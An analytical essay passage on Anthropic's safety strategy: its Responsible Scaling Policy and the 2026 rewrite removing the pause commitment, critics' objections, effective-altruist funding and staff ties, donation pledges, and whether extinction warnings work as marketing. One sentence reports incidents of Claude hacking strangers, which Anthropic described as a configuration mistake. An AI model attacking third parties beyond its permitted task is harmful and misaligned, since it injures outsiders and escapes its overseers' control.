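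These are good reasons for safety researchers to have access to powerful models, but not necessarily to build and sell them. A developer could give outside researchers access, or keep a model for research, as Anthropic did in 2022. Anthropic replies that research alone isn't enough, because someone must also know how to build the latest findings into real products quickly. It admits that this creates a difficult trade-off, since safety research could speed up the deployment of dangerous technology. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, made models both better behaved and much easier to sell. Anthropic acknowledges the long debate over whether this was safety research, and maintains that it was.

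The fourth reason is the most important if AI safety proves very hard. Anthropic described scenarios ranging from optimistic, where existing methods are nearly good enough, to pessimistic, where nobody can control a system much more intelligent than people. In a pessimistic scenario, it said, its job would be to collect the evidence and "sound the alarm" so that the world's institutions could prevent the development of dangerous AI. It said it should act as if it might be in such a scenario until it had good evidence otherwise.

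Three years later, Anthropic conceded that it had found such evidence hard to produce. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of dangerous biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing these tests doesn't show that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous. By the time such a study finishes, more powerful models are available. So frontier research has not yet given Anthropic evidence of danger that would convince others.

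### Selling the models

Claude's constitution describes commercial success as central to Anthropic's mission, because it pays for research on frontier models and gives the company more influence over policy and industry norms. It adds that Anthropic must be willing to give up that success whenever the mission requires it, despite strong incentives not to.

OpenAI's history supports the first part of this, because donations covered only a small fraction of what it expected AGI to cost. The second part is harder to believe as the sums grow. Anthropic has made deals for $500 billion worth of computing power, according to a list that the advocate Nathan Calvin published in October 2026. To meet commitments on that scale and give its investors the return they expect, Anthropic needs a steady supply of better models to sell. It therefore has less freedom to stop than it had in 2022, when it could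 leave Claude unreleased.

### Who followed Anthropic

The race to the top is the easiest part of the argument to test. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), the first framework of its kind, in September 2023. In a review of the policy, Anthropic (2026) claims that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks "within a few months". OpenAI published its framework in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, counts 11 companies that have adopted similar frameworks since. Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union then began to require such documents. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, even the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, a frequent critic, credits the RSP with getting OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write theirs.

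Anthropic's example was only one reason other companies adopted safety frameworks. The research group METR had developed the idea in 2023 with Holden Karnofsky, who had earlier sat on OpenAI's board for Open Philanthropy, and they pitched it to companies. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, governments got many AI companies to promise to publish such frameworks. Anthropic showed that a leading company could adopt one and keep growing, which probably made the idea easier for METR and governments to promote.

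Companies can also copy the form of a competitor's safety policy more easily than its strength. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded 12 companies in December 2025 on 65 weighted criteria. The criteria were adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and covered identifying, analysing and reducing risks and governing the whole process. Anthropic came first with 34% and Cohere, a Canadian developer, came last with 8%. The median was 18%. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%, so companies lacked many measures that at least one competitor had already adopted.

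The details are more discouraging than the totals. Every company scored below 25% for defining how much risk it would accept, and several used words such as "severe" without saying how to measure them. Most kept discretion over whether to pause. Anthropic scored 75% for having a senior executive responsible for risk, while the median company scored zero. Stelling and colleagues graded what companies had written rather than what they did, and they warn that scoring involves judgement. They also note that aviation and nuclear power have had decades to develop their standards.

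The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, grades companies' conduct as well as their documents. In the December 2025 edition of its AI Safety Index, Anthropic and OpenAI both received a C+, the highest grade among the eight companies. No company got better than a D for its plans to prevent an existential catastrophe. On this evidence, Anthropic leads and other companies have partly followed it, but both sets of graders consider even Anthropic far from adequate.

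### The promise Anthropic withdrew

The original RSP used if-then rules. If a model crossed a threshold, such as being able to help people make biological weapons, Anthropic had to have matching safeguards in place, and it had to stop if it could not build them in time. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the last version before the rewrite, described this as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that kept the risk acceptable.

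The rules changed what Anthropic did. In May 2025 it activated its third level of safeguards, ASL-3, including filters that block dangerous questions about chemical and biological weapons. Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 to work on the RSP, believes the company would not have made these filters so hard to evade without something like the policy. The filters needed work from many departments with other priorities, and because of the RSP, everyone knew the goal was mandatory.

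That same month, however, Anthropic narrowed the matching security standard so that it no longer covered theft by technically sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that few employees could steal a model and that the dangers at this level came mostly from large numbers of users. That may be correct, but Anthropic relaxed the requirement just as it was about to apply.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the general promise to stop. It lists measures that Anthropic plans to take whatever its rivals do, and a more demanding set that it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic says of the second set that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

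Besides the ambiguous tests, Anthropic blamed politics and cost. Governments had become more interested in winning the AI race than in regulating it, and one company might not be able to build the safeguards for more capable models. RAND, a research organisation that advises the US government, had concluded that protecting a model from theft by the most capable states was "currently not possible".

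Anthropic's main argument was that the danger depends on every developer, so a careful company that pauses while others continue may reduce the total risk very little. The least careful developers would then set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do research and influence policy. Kaplan told Time magazine, in remarks quoted by Futurism, that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models".

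Karnofsky led the rewrite, and his defence in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* is franker than the company's. He thinks the old policy had begun to distort Anthropic's judgement of risk. If staff declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, the policy would require a pause or slowdown that could badly damage the company and, in his view, do the public little good. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models had not crossed those thresholds. He doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable decisions as a result, but he wanted to remove that pressure.

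He adds that Anthropic could always revise the RSP, that its text had long allowed for rivals who didn't follow similar rules, and that the company was to blame for giving a stronger impression. He doesn't believe any frontier company would pause for long because of a policy like this. GovAI's researchers partly agree. They think it's better for a company to be honest about its limits than to leave promises in place that it won't keep, but they fear other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

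Karnofsky makes a reasonable case against the old rule, and an even better one against letting a company measure the risks of its own products. When a self-imposed rule threatened the business, the people measuring those risks came under pressure. The rewrite makes it easier for them to report an alarming result, because such a result now has much smaller consequences for the company.

RSP v3 still contains some obligations, so the objection in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that "nothing in RSP v3 is a commitment" goes too far. Anthropic must publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. If the report justifies going ahead partly by citing the dangers that other developers create anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve it. Anthropic also promises to delay development in two situations. The first is when it has or will soon have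 a "highly capable" model, has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, and cannot yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The second is when all its serious competitors can make such an argument and Anthropic has not yet matched them.

Neither situation is a close race against less careful rivals, which Anthropic expects and its critics fear most. OpenAI's Charter had a similar gap. It included a promise to help a safety-conscious rival that was about to win, but had no provision for slowing down when competing with a reckless one. Anthropic also judges for itself whether it has a significant lead and whether a model is highly capable. In version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, released in July 2026, it specified that a model would not count as highly capable if AI tools were greatly speeding up research but other factors kept overall progress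 constant. The threshold is supposed to detect the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems are used to build more capable ones with less and less human involvement. Anthropic admits that the threshold has been hard to define.

An April amendment added that Anthropic might also pause in other circumstances. Under the current policy, the company would "strongly consider" doing so but is not required to.

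The rewrite also limits what anyone can expect from a race to the top. Karnofsky observes that regulators find it much easier to require what companies already do, and he hopes to see more safety practices that don't slow companies down. Rivals have copied reports, filters and frameworks, which are relatively easy to adopt. They had no comparable reason to copy a pause, which Anthropic no longer promises.

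### Calvin's list and Amodei's

In October 2026, Anthropic tried to answer its critics after someone leaked an AI bill it had drafted for Congress. Nathan Calvin, chief strategy officer of the advocacy group Encode AI, wrote on 19 October that Anthropic was "still not really engaging with the heart" of the issue. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists Calvin's nine concerns.

Four of Calvin's complaints concerned the company's growth and speed. Anthropic had its own chip design team, $500 billion in computing deals, and a model that "leads" 26% of its AI development tasks, and it was spending heavily on computing power to accelerate its AI research. Calvin also criticised the rewritten RSP and a weaker "frontier compliance framework" that has no binding rules for models used only inside the company. His other complaints were political. In a letter to Congress that it later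 walked back, Anthropic had said that incidents in which Claude hacked strangers were best understood as a configuration mistake and not as evidence of misaligned goals. It had also commented that "you can't do safety from second place" after a White House accord on AI, and had written the draft bill.

Amodei answered on 21 October. He thanked Calvin and agreed that Anthropic could have handled the letter, the comment and the bill better. He defended the RSP changes and the compliance framework as necessary flexibility. He argued that the items about growth were ordinary business and predated the call to pace the frontier. He also said that many of Calvin's complaints followed from a strategy Anthropic had held for years, and that he was proud of its record. He then listed nine things the company had done in the past year that helped safety and either cost it money or weakened its position.

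To count as a costly signal, each item needs checking for other motives. Those in the last column are possibilities, not findings.

| What Amodei cited | What it cost Anthropic | Why a less sincere company might do it |
|---|---|---|
| Clashing with the Pentagon over surveillance and autonomous weapons | The Pentagon blacklisted it | To keep staff and customers who oppose such uses |
| Very strict filters on biology | Frustrated customers, and a selling point for rivals | To avoid blame for an attack |
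| Refusing to sell to Chinese-controlled companies | Lost sales | To make its models harder to copy |
| Keeping Mythos from general release from February to June | Part of a lead of several months | To gain publicity from a model too dangerous to release |
| Giving 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund | A share of the company's value | To improve its name before a stock market listing |
| Supporting California's AI safety law | Political risk | It already published the kind of framework the law requires |
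| Publishing long reports on its models | Staff time and embarrassing disclosures | To reassure business customers |
| Supporting export controls | Friction with opponents of the controls | To hold back Chinese competitors |
| Amodei's essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* | Very little | To gain influence |

The dispute with the Pentagon is the strongest evidence that Anthropic is sincere. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) describes a "bitter fight" over whether the military could use Claude for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, which ended with Anthropic's blacklisting in February. A company that cared only about revenue would probably have given way to so large a customer. But the limits Anthropic defended concern how governments use AI against people today. The dispute shows that its leaders will lose business over a principle, but it is less evidence of whether they would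 stop building a model that might escape control.

The biology filters are nearly as good a signal, and they bear directly on catastrophic risk. They make Anthropic's models less convenient to use every day, and Amodei says rivals sometimes use this as a selling point against the company. The delay to Mythos is harder to judge. Amodei wrote that Anthropic "likely sacrificed a significant chunk" of its lead, and a small group of partners could use the models only for cyber defence while it strengthened the safeguards. Thompson accepts that the caution may have been justified, but he also understands why cynics saw it as marketing. Mowshowitz thinks the nine decisions did require substantial sacrifices and none was a nefarious scheme, but that other legitimate considerations forced the decision in several cases.

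Amodei's list of past sacrifices answers the accusation that Anthropic's concern for safety is only talk. It is a weaker answer to Calvin, who was asking what the company will do next. Past sacrifices are evidence about the people who made them, and those people may leave, change their minds or face a choice that requires a far greater sacrifice. The promise to stop was supposed to cover that choice. Amodei defended removing the promise by saying that Anthropic needs to be flexible, but Anthropic would also want flexibility if Thompson were right about it.

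## Anthropic's early investors, its staff and its distance from effective altruism

Anthropic's founders were able to fund the company in 2021 because a few rich people already shared their fears about AI. Several of them were also major funders of effective altruism, and some knew the founders personally. By November 2026, Amazon and Google were among the largest outside shareholders, and Anthropic's president had told a reporter that she did not identify with effective altruism.

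### The first $704 million

Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in DeepMind, led Anthropic's first funding round in 2021, which raised $124 million. Anthropic named Dustin Moskovitz, James McClave, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the Center for Emerging Risk Research among the other investors. The Center has since become Macroscopic Ventures, according to the Effective Altruism Forum's page on Anthropic. Anthropic had no product to sell at the time, and Dario Amodei said it would concentrate on research for the time being.

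In April 2022 Anthropic, which then had about 40 employees, announced a second funding round of $580 million, led by Sam Bankman-Fried, the head of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. It also listed Tallinn, McClave, the Center and Bankman-Fried's colleagues Caroline Ellison and Nishad Singh as investors. Unchained reported that FTX paid $500 million for about 8% of the company through a subsidiary called Clifton Bay. Unchained and the American Bankruptcy Institute both date the purchase to 2021. If all of it counted towards the second round, FTX supplied 86% of that round and 71% of everything Anthropic had raised by then. The total share from effective altruist backers was higher, because Tallinn, Moskovitz and the Center also contributed, but Anthropic did not publish individual amounts.

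FTX went bankrupt in November 2022. In 2024 the people winding it up agreed to sell two-thirds of its Anthropic shares to 24 buyers for $884 million, according to The Block's *FTX to sell two-thirds of Anthropic stake for $884 million*. ATIC Third International Investment, an Abu Dhabi investment company, took more than half of them for $500 million, and Jane Street, the trading firm where Bankman-Fried once worked, spent $100 million. That price valued FTX's whole stake at about $1.3 billion, more than two and a half times what it had paid. The largest block of shares bought with a leading effective altruist's money therefore went mostly to financial institutions, and the proceeds went to FTX's bankruptcy estate instead of to charity.

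### Amazon, Google and the shrinking share

Large technology companies then began to invest more than any charitable donor could. Many of the figures below are upper limits, since the companies often made part of the money conditional.

| Date | Backers | Amount | Share from EA-linked backers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Tallinn, Moskovitz, the Center for Emerging Risk Research, Schmidt, McClave and others | $124 million | Unpublished, probably large |
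| 2022 | FTX, Ellison, Singh, Tallinn, the Center, McClave | $580 million | At least 86%, if all FTX's money belongs here |
| Autumn 2023 | Amazon, Google | Up to $6 billion | None |
| Late 2025 | Microsoft, Nvidia | Up to $15 billion | None |
| April 2026 | Google | Up to $40 billion | None |

The 2023 figures come from ABI and the later ones from Fortune (2026). The table leaves out venture capital firms. Two of them, Menlo and Lightspeed, each held about $25 billion of Anthropic's shares in November 2026, according to *Anthropic IPO leaves Menlo and Lightspeed with $25bn stakes each* (Dina, 2026). In the second quarter of 2026, PitchBook (2026) put the total capital Anthropic had used at $126.8 billion. The first two rounds come to about 0.6% of that.

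Early investors bought at a low price, so as Anthropic raised more money, their share of the company fell more slowly than their share of the total invested. Google had to commit billions for its present stake, which *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) puts at 13.4%, citing the prospectus for Anthropic's stock market listing. Amazon holds 14.6%. Tallinn's much smaller investment still made him a billionaire, Forbes Kazakhstan (2026) reported.

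Moskovitz's stake would also be worth billions, but he no longer owns it. He and his wife Cari Tuna moved it into a nonprofit in early 2025 so that they would not profit personally, according to a New York Times article quoted in Matrice Jacobine's *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (2026). Moskovitz had also been a non-voting observer on Anthropic's board. On the day Anthropic listed its shares, he said that the couple had invested "to promote safety, not racing", and that Anthropic and its rivals should slow down.

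Few investors give up billions of dollars to avoid a conflict of interest, so the transfer is good evidence that Moskovitz meant what he said. It is harder to judge because his spokesman didn't name the nonprofit, so outsiders can't check whether it funds groups that monitor Anthropic. His experience also suggests that early investors got more access than power. He could hear what the directors were discussing, but five years later he was publicly asking them to change course.

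### Pledges, a marriage and a hiring network

Giving What We Can, a charity that William MacAskill co-founded, asks people to pledge at least 10% of their income to effective charities. Dario Amodei was the 43rd person to sign, and Amanda Askell, a philosopher who joined Anthropic early on, was the 67th. Askell was formerly married to MacAskill. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark has also signed, and another co-founder, Ben Mann, published a 2019 blog post called "Why I now identify as an Effective Altruist", according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?*.

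Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, is married to Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell and Open Philanthropy before he joined Anthropic. Karnofsky is also a former housemate of her brother. In November 2025 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith announced that he was leaving Open Philanthropy for Anthropic.

*Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that most of Anthropic's first employees came from the AI safety community, and many from effective altruism. Nearly 30 Anthropic employees, three of them recruiters, registered for an effective altruism conference in San Francisco in February 2026. By Transformer's count, that was more than twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence laboratory combined. But Anthropic had more than 5,000 employees by November, so those who registered were a small fraction of its staff.

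These ties help explain how a new company raised $704 million within about a year. The investors already believed that AI could be catastrophic, and they could judge the founders through people they knew. Anthropic's founders, early backers and first employees mostly accepted that powerful AI was coming soon and that careful people should help build it. Their agreement is weaker evidence for that view than if they had reached it separately, because many had read the same arguments and learned from one another, so they could all have made the same mistake.

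That doesn't show that they made one. Whether language models improve with more computing power does not depend on who lived with whom. The ties also don't show that the founders are insincere. Amodei and Askell signed their pledges before OpenAI existed, when effective altruism was small and neither had an AI company to promote. If anything, that is evidence that they cared about doing good.

### The trustees

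In March 2025 all three members of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can elect most of Anthropic's directors, had some connection to effective altruism. Zachary Robinson ran the Centre for Effective Altruism. Neil Buddy Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, had been a managing director at GiveWell. Kanika Bahl ran Evidence Action, a global health charity that GiveWell had supported for years. Bahl's connection is the weakest, since she worked in global health before the movement began, and a charity may not share its donors' philosophy.

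Bahl and Robinson left in January 2026. In Anthropic's announcement (2026), both praised the company's leaders, and Robinson said he was impressed by how well their commitment to safety had lasted as the company grew. According to Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, Shah chaired the trust by October, and its other members were the former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke, the Harvard astrophysicist Christopher Stubbs and Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank. One seat was empty. The share of trustees with a background in effective altruism had therefore fallen from three out of three to one out of four.

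Anthropic may have wanted to end an awkward association with effective altruism, but it had another good reason to look for trustees outside the movement. It said AI would affect international security and society as a whole, and three people from one small movement could hardly have represented all of that. Existing trustees choose new ones in consultation with the company, so trustees with ties to effective altruism helped choose people without such ties.

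Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, became a trustee in January 2026 and left the trust in August to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. Anthropic says trustees own no shares and are paid only for their time, which is meant to keep them independent of its managers. But a trustee who might later want a job from those managers still has a reason to please them. Nothing public suggests that Cuéllar acted on such a motive.

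### What Amodei and Askell told Wired

In a March 2025 Wired article about Anthropic, Daniela Amodei said, "I'm not the expert on effective altruism." She said she didn't identify with the terminology and had the impression that it was "a bit of an outdated term". Askell said she had met effective altruists at Anthropic, "but it's not a theme of the organization or anything".

On 30 March a pseudonymous writer on the Effective Altruism Forum accused Anthropic of a lack of candour, in a post whose title echoed the phrase OpenAI's board used when it dismissed Altman. The writer listed the pledges, the shared house, the trustees, the early investors and the first of Anthropic's company values, which is to make decisions that "maximize positive outcomes for humanity in the long run". That wording is closer to longtermism than the mission statements all three companies were using in 2023.

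The writer accepted that the Amodeis could choose not to call themselves effective altruists, and did not want Anthropic to brand itself that way. But the writer objected to the suggestion that the ties were weak, when anyone could look them up, and argued that if Anthropic was evasive about something so easy to check, people had less reason to trust it when more was at stake.

The best reply was that having effective altruist friends and funders isn't the same as holding effective altruist beliefs. One commenter pointed out that the pledges were more than ten years old and that some early signatories had since rejected the movement. People can also care about doing good without joining the effective altruist community. On this reading, Amodei was telling the truth about what she calls herself, and Askell was right that Anthropic is a company and not a branch of a movement. Others noted that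 the case rested on two short quotations, given without the questions that prompted them, and said this was too little to prove a deliberate communications policy.

An Anthropic employee who identifies as an effective altruist described the company as "vastly more EA-flavored than almost any other large company", but vastly less so than the movement's own organisations. The employee thought that the two quotations were misleading in isolation, but that anyone can sound bad when a journalist picks out their most awkward remarks.

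Critics answered that a statement can be literally true and still mislead. Someone who read only Askell's remark might think Anthropic was like Google, where an employee occasionally meets an effective altruist. They would not guess that leading figures in the movement had funded the company or that all its trustees had connections to the movement. Askell herself does not seem to have been hiding her own connection, since her website still mentioned her pledge.

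Amodei's claim not to be an expert is the hardest to defend. Her husband co-founded two of the organisations that shaped the movement, and one commenter found the couple's 2017 wedding website, which said they were both excited about effective altruism. Several people thought it was unkind to use the website in this way. Being married to an expert doesn't make her one, but she clearly knew far more than her answer suggested.

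The two remarks played down Anthropic's origins, though neither was provably a lie. Both women had an obvious reason to be cautious, because many people associated effective altruism with Bankman-Fried's fraud and, rightly or wrongly, with the attempt to remove Altman. But avoiding the label made it harder for readers to see where some of Anthropic's assumptions came from, and the evasion drew more attention to the connection than a plain answer would have.

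### Giving the money away

Anthropic's founders and employees may soon give away large sums. Fortune (2026) reported in January that all seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. Other employees have promised to donate shares that could be worth billions, and Anthropic has said it will match their gifts.

Transformer used a Forbes estimate that each founder owned about 1.8% of the company. The founders' pledges then come to

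7 × 1.8% × 80% ≈ 10% of Anthropic

That was about $38 billion at the company's February 2026 valuation of $380 billion, or more than nine times what Moskovitz and Tuna had given through Coefficient Giving. It would be $100 billion at a valuation of $1 trillion, and $160 billion at the $1.6 trillion that Dina reported for Anthropic's first week on the stock market. The real figures will be somewhat lower because new shares have reduced each founder's percentage. The founders also planned to sell $1.75 billion of stock in the listing, according to Dina's *Anthropic IPO* (2026).

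Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) promised 5% of the company's shares to a new fund if shareholders approve. The board may add another 2% each time the company's value rises by half above a set baseline. Anthropic owns the fund outright and says it might make large donations to charities or give money directly to groups such as workers harmed by AI. It has ruled out using the shares for lobbying or political donations.

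Nobody knows how much of this money will reach AI safety groups. If the founders gave them a tenth of $100 billion over ten years, the groups would receive $1 billion a year, more than thirty times what the field's only major foundation was spending when Greaves and MacAskill wrote. But donors who follow GiveWell's advice will mostly pay for malaria nets, medicines and vaccines. Some employees prefer to fund politics, and Transformer found that they had given a total of $401,250 to support four candidates.

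The donors could also change their minds. No law forces anyone to keep a Giving What We Can pledge. David Callahan, editor of the news site Inside Philanthropy, told Transformer that very rich people often give little at first because they are busy, but he expected Anthropic's founders to follow through eventually. Charities have reason to be careful, since some had counted on grants from Bankman-Fried that never arrived or that they had to return. Yet many people in the movement are already adjusting their plans. In December 2025 Jeff Kaufman, who works on detecting new pandemics, suggested giving sooner, because a dollar would do more good before the new money arrived than after.

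### When reviewers depend on shareholders

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy calls for outside reviewers with no financial interest in the company. Few nonprofits have the skills to do this work, and those that do are natural recipients of donations from Anthropic's employees. Karnofsky has acknowledged this, writing that many employees are socially part of the AI safety community and could become "a major source of donations" for potential reviewers.

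These donors could influence their critics without asking for anything, because a group that hopes for a grant may soften its reports. The donations will also be mostly Anthropic shares or cash from selling them, so their value depends on how well the company does. In the calculation above, a fall in Anthropic's value from $1.6 trillion to $1 trillion cuts the founders' pledges by about $60 billion. A safety group that persuaded Congress to slow AI development could therefore reduce its own future funding.

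The nonprofits have prepared for this unevenly. METR, which tests whether AI models are dangerous, told Transformer that it takes no money from AI companies, their executives or people it works with directly on major risk decisions. That rule allows gifts from many ordinary employees, but METR said it is usually much stricter in practice and has turned donations down. Epoch AI, which tracks progress in AI, accepts money from the large laboratories. The Center for AI Safety, FAR AI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had no published policy on gifts from the laboratories' employees. Transformer's own main funder is Moskovitz's and Tuna's Coefficient Giving, which shows how few independent observers the field has.

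Strict rules that keep reviewers from taking shareholders' money can't make those shareholders fund opposition to their company. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, which campaigns to halt frontier AI development, has accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund her "because they serve Anthropic's interests". She has not shown that this was the reason, and a funder could refuse because it doubts that protests work. Moskovitz's call for a slowdown also fits badly with her accusation. But most donors acting in good faith will still choose groups whose approach they already find sensible, and people who made their fortunes at Anthropic are unlikely to think it should be shut down.

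## Whether warnings of extinction sell AI products and crowd out present harms

Many critics believe that AI companies profit from talk of danger, and that such talk draws attention away from people whom AI is already harming. Their usual example is a one-sentence statement published on 30 May 2023, in which the Center for AI Safety wrote that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside risks such as nuclear war and pandemics.

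### The statement and its signatories

Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei all signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, which warns of extinction from AI. So did Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists in the world according to the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). Other signatories include Shane Legg, Ilya Sutskever, Microsoft's chief technology officer Kevin Scott, two co-founders of Elon Musk's company xAI, a congressman and the climate campaigner Bill McKibben. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, reported that more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed. None of Meta's leaders had. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) reported that Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, was among those missing.

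Two months earlier, an open letter had called for laboratories to stop training more powerful systems for six months. The Los Angeles Times' *Prominent AI leaders warn of ‘risk of extinction’ from new technology* (2023) pointed out that executives of the major AI companies did not support it. The sentence they did sign called for no pause, law or spending, so their signatures are weak evidence of what they would give up. But a wish to sell AI can't explain why a climate campaigner signed, or why Hinton did, since he had just left Google so that he could speak freely about the dangers.

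On the day the statement appeared, the technology writer Alex Kantrowitz called the Center's funding opaque and wondered whether the campaign was connected to executives' calls for regulation. Most of the money came through Open Philanthropy, whose main funder, Dustin Moskovitz, then held shares in Anthropic. VentureBeat reported that Musk had helped persuade AI leaders to sign, and that in July he made the Center's director, Dan Hendrycks, an adviser to xAI. The Center therefore had ties to people with money in AI, but nothing public suggests that those people wrote or funded the statement to sell anything.

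### Fear as a sales pitch

Brian Merchant, the Los Angeles Times' technology columnist, argued in *Afraid of AI?* (March 2023) that an executive's "apocalyptic doomsaying" about his own product is good marketing. He reasoned that ordinary users will try a frightening service out of curiosity, and that businesses will buy it because they fear that their competitors will. He cited the historian David Noble, who found that this fear drove much of the factory automation of the 1970s and 1980s.

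Some of Merchant's evidence concerned jobs. OpenAI had just released a working paper, written with researchers at the University of Pennsylvania, which estimated that language models could affect at least half the tasks in about 19% of jobs. A manager who reads that estimate learns what the software might save on wages. A warning about extinction offers no such information and might put off a cautious buyer. The argument that warnings sell AI products therefore explains warnings about unemployment much better than warnings about extinction.

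The debate over extinction warnings resumed in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that AI's developers "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the decade is out, and that this was "not a marketing stunt". Evan Hubinger, who stayed at the company, put the chance of extinction within ten years above 10%. Richard Seymour replied in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) that this was "criti-hype", a word coined by Lee Vinsel of Virginia Tech for criticism that feeds on hype and adds to it. Seymour argues that people who say their work might end the world are also saying that it matters more than anything else and deserves unprecedented investment. Marx (2026) likewise argues in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World* that predictions of disaster impress investors.

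Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, said that when companies say "AI", they mean "venture capitalists, please give us money" (quoted in Tech Policy Lab's *Science fiction AI is nowhere near reality*, 2026).

Neither Seymour nor Michael Serazio, who teaches communication at Boston College, accuses Coxon or Hubinger of lying. Serazio (2026), in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, argues that a true warning can still work as advertising, "intentional or not", because an AI able to wipe out civilisation "can surely handle some work emails". Legg's 2009 lecture, given before DeepMind existed, and the private emails among OpenAI's founders both suggest that the fear was real, but evidence of sincerity does not answer Serazio's argument. His charge is also milder, because if the danger is real, people need to hear about it, whatever the effect on the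 company's share price.

Cal Newport, a computer scientist, rejects this middle ground. In *Dear AI Companies*, he calls the companies' warnings "doom trolling" and compares Anthropic to a hypothetical Ford that announces its trucks may soon burst into flames, then says it can do nothing while less cautious carmakers exist. He argues that if the companies believe their warnings, they must stop at once and do all they can to stop everyone else. If they don't, he says, they are frightening millions of people to enrich a few shareholders.

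The comparison with Ford leaves out Anthropic's argument that little of the danger would go away if it alone stopped building AI. Ford could remove the danger from a truck by no longer making it. Someone who accepts Anthropic's argument can believe the warning and keep building AI without being cynical, even if the argument is wrong. Newport's demand that the companies try to stop their rivals is harder to answer, and for years they did little to meet it. They partly met it in September 2026, when they jointly endorsed a slower pace.

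None of these writers offers evidence that an extinction warning led a customer to pay more or an investor to give more. Serazio's own research even suggests that the companies don't rely on such warnings to sell AI. He studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found themes such as efficiency and helping people to start businesses. Other commercials promote AI for organising a book club or writing a child's fan letter, so the companies seem to be selling convenience when they advertise on television.

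The claim that fear attracts investment and staff has better support, at least for Anthropic's early years. But many of the company's first backers and employees were already worried about AI. The founders' warnings helped them decide whom to back, which is different from convincing strangers that a product is powerful.

### Companies that warned and companies that did not

If talk of danger brings in money, companies that rely on it should raise capital more easily than those that don't. Safe Superintelligence (SSI) comes closest to selling safety alone. Sutskever founded it with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy in June 2024, after leaving OpenAI. Its only stated goal is to build a safe superintelligence, and it has had no revenue. Within three months it had raised $1 billion at a valuation of $5 billion, and a year later investors valued it at about $30 billion, according to 智东西's *Ilya获黄仁勋重金押注！10倍算力供给，50亿美金投资在路上了？*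 (2026). Its LinkedIn page listed 33 people. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported that it had raised $7 billion by August 2026. The chipmaker Nvidia had taken a substantial stake the month before, which SSI said would let it increase its computing power tenfold within a year, according to Dina's *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (2026).

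SSI has raised billions with safety in its name and nothing to sell, but that doesn't show that its investors wanted safety. They were also backing Sutskever, who helped create AlexNet, the image-recognition program that set off the current AI boom in 2012. And the company promises superintelligence in its name as well as safety. One of its first backers was Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm whose co-founder Marc Andreessen has publicly dismissed the fear that AI will kill everyone. Nvidia had a commercial reason to invest, since SSI will use many of its chips.

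xAI makes a less tidy contrast than its mission suggests. Musk founded it in 2023 to "understand the universe", which sounds like a research programme with no interest in safety. But he had warned about extinction for years, and he argued that the safest AI would be one that was "maximally curious and truth-seeking". Investors therefore heard about danger from him too, if not from the mission statement.

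xAI was also a benefit corporation, Nevada's equivalent of a PBC. Its stated purpose was to have a "material positive impact on society and the environment", and Nevada law required an outside assessment every year, according to The Decoder's *xAI follows OpenAI and Anthropic with benefit corporation structure*. In May 2024 it quietly gave up that status, as MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada* reported from state records. Musk was suing OpenAI at the time for abandoning its charitable mission. xAI went on to raise billions of dollars, so a legal promise to serve the public was evidently not something its investors insisted on.

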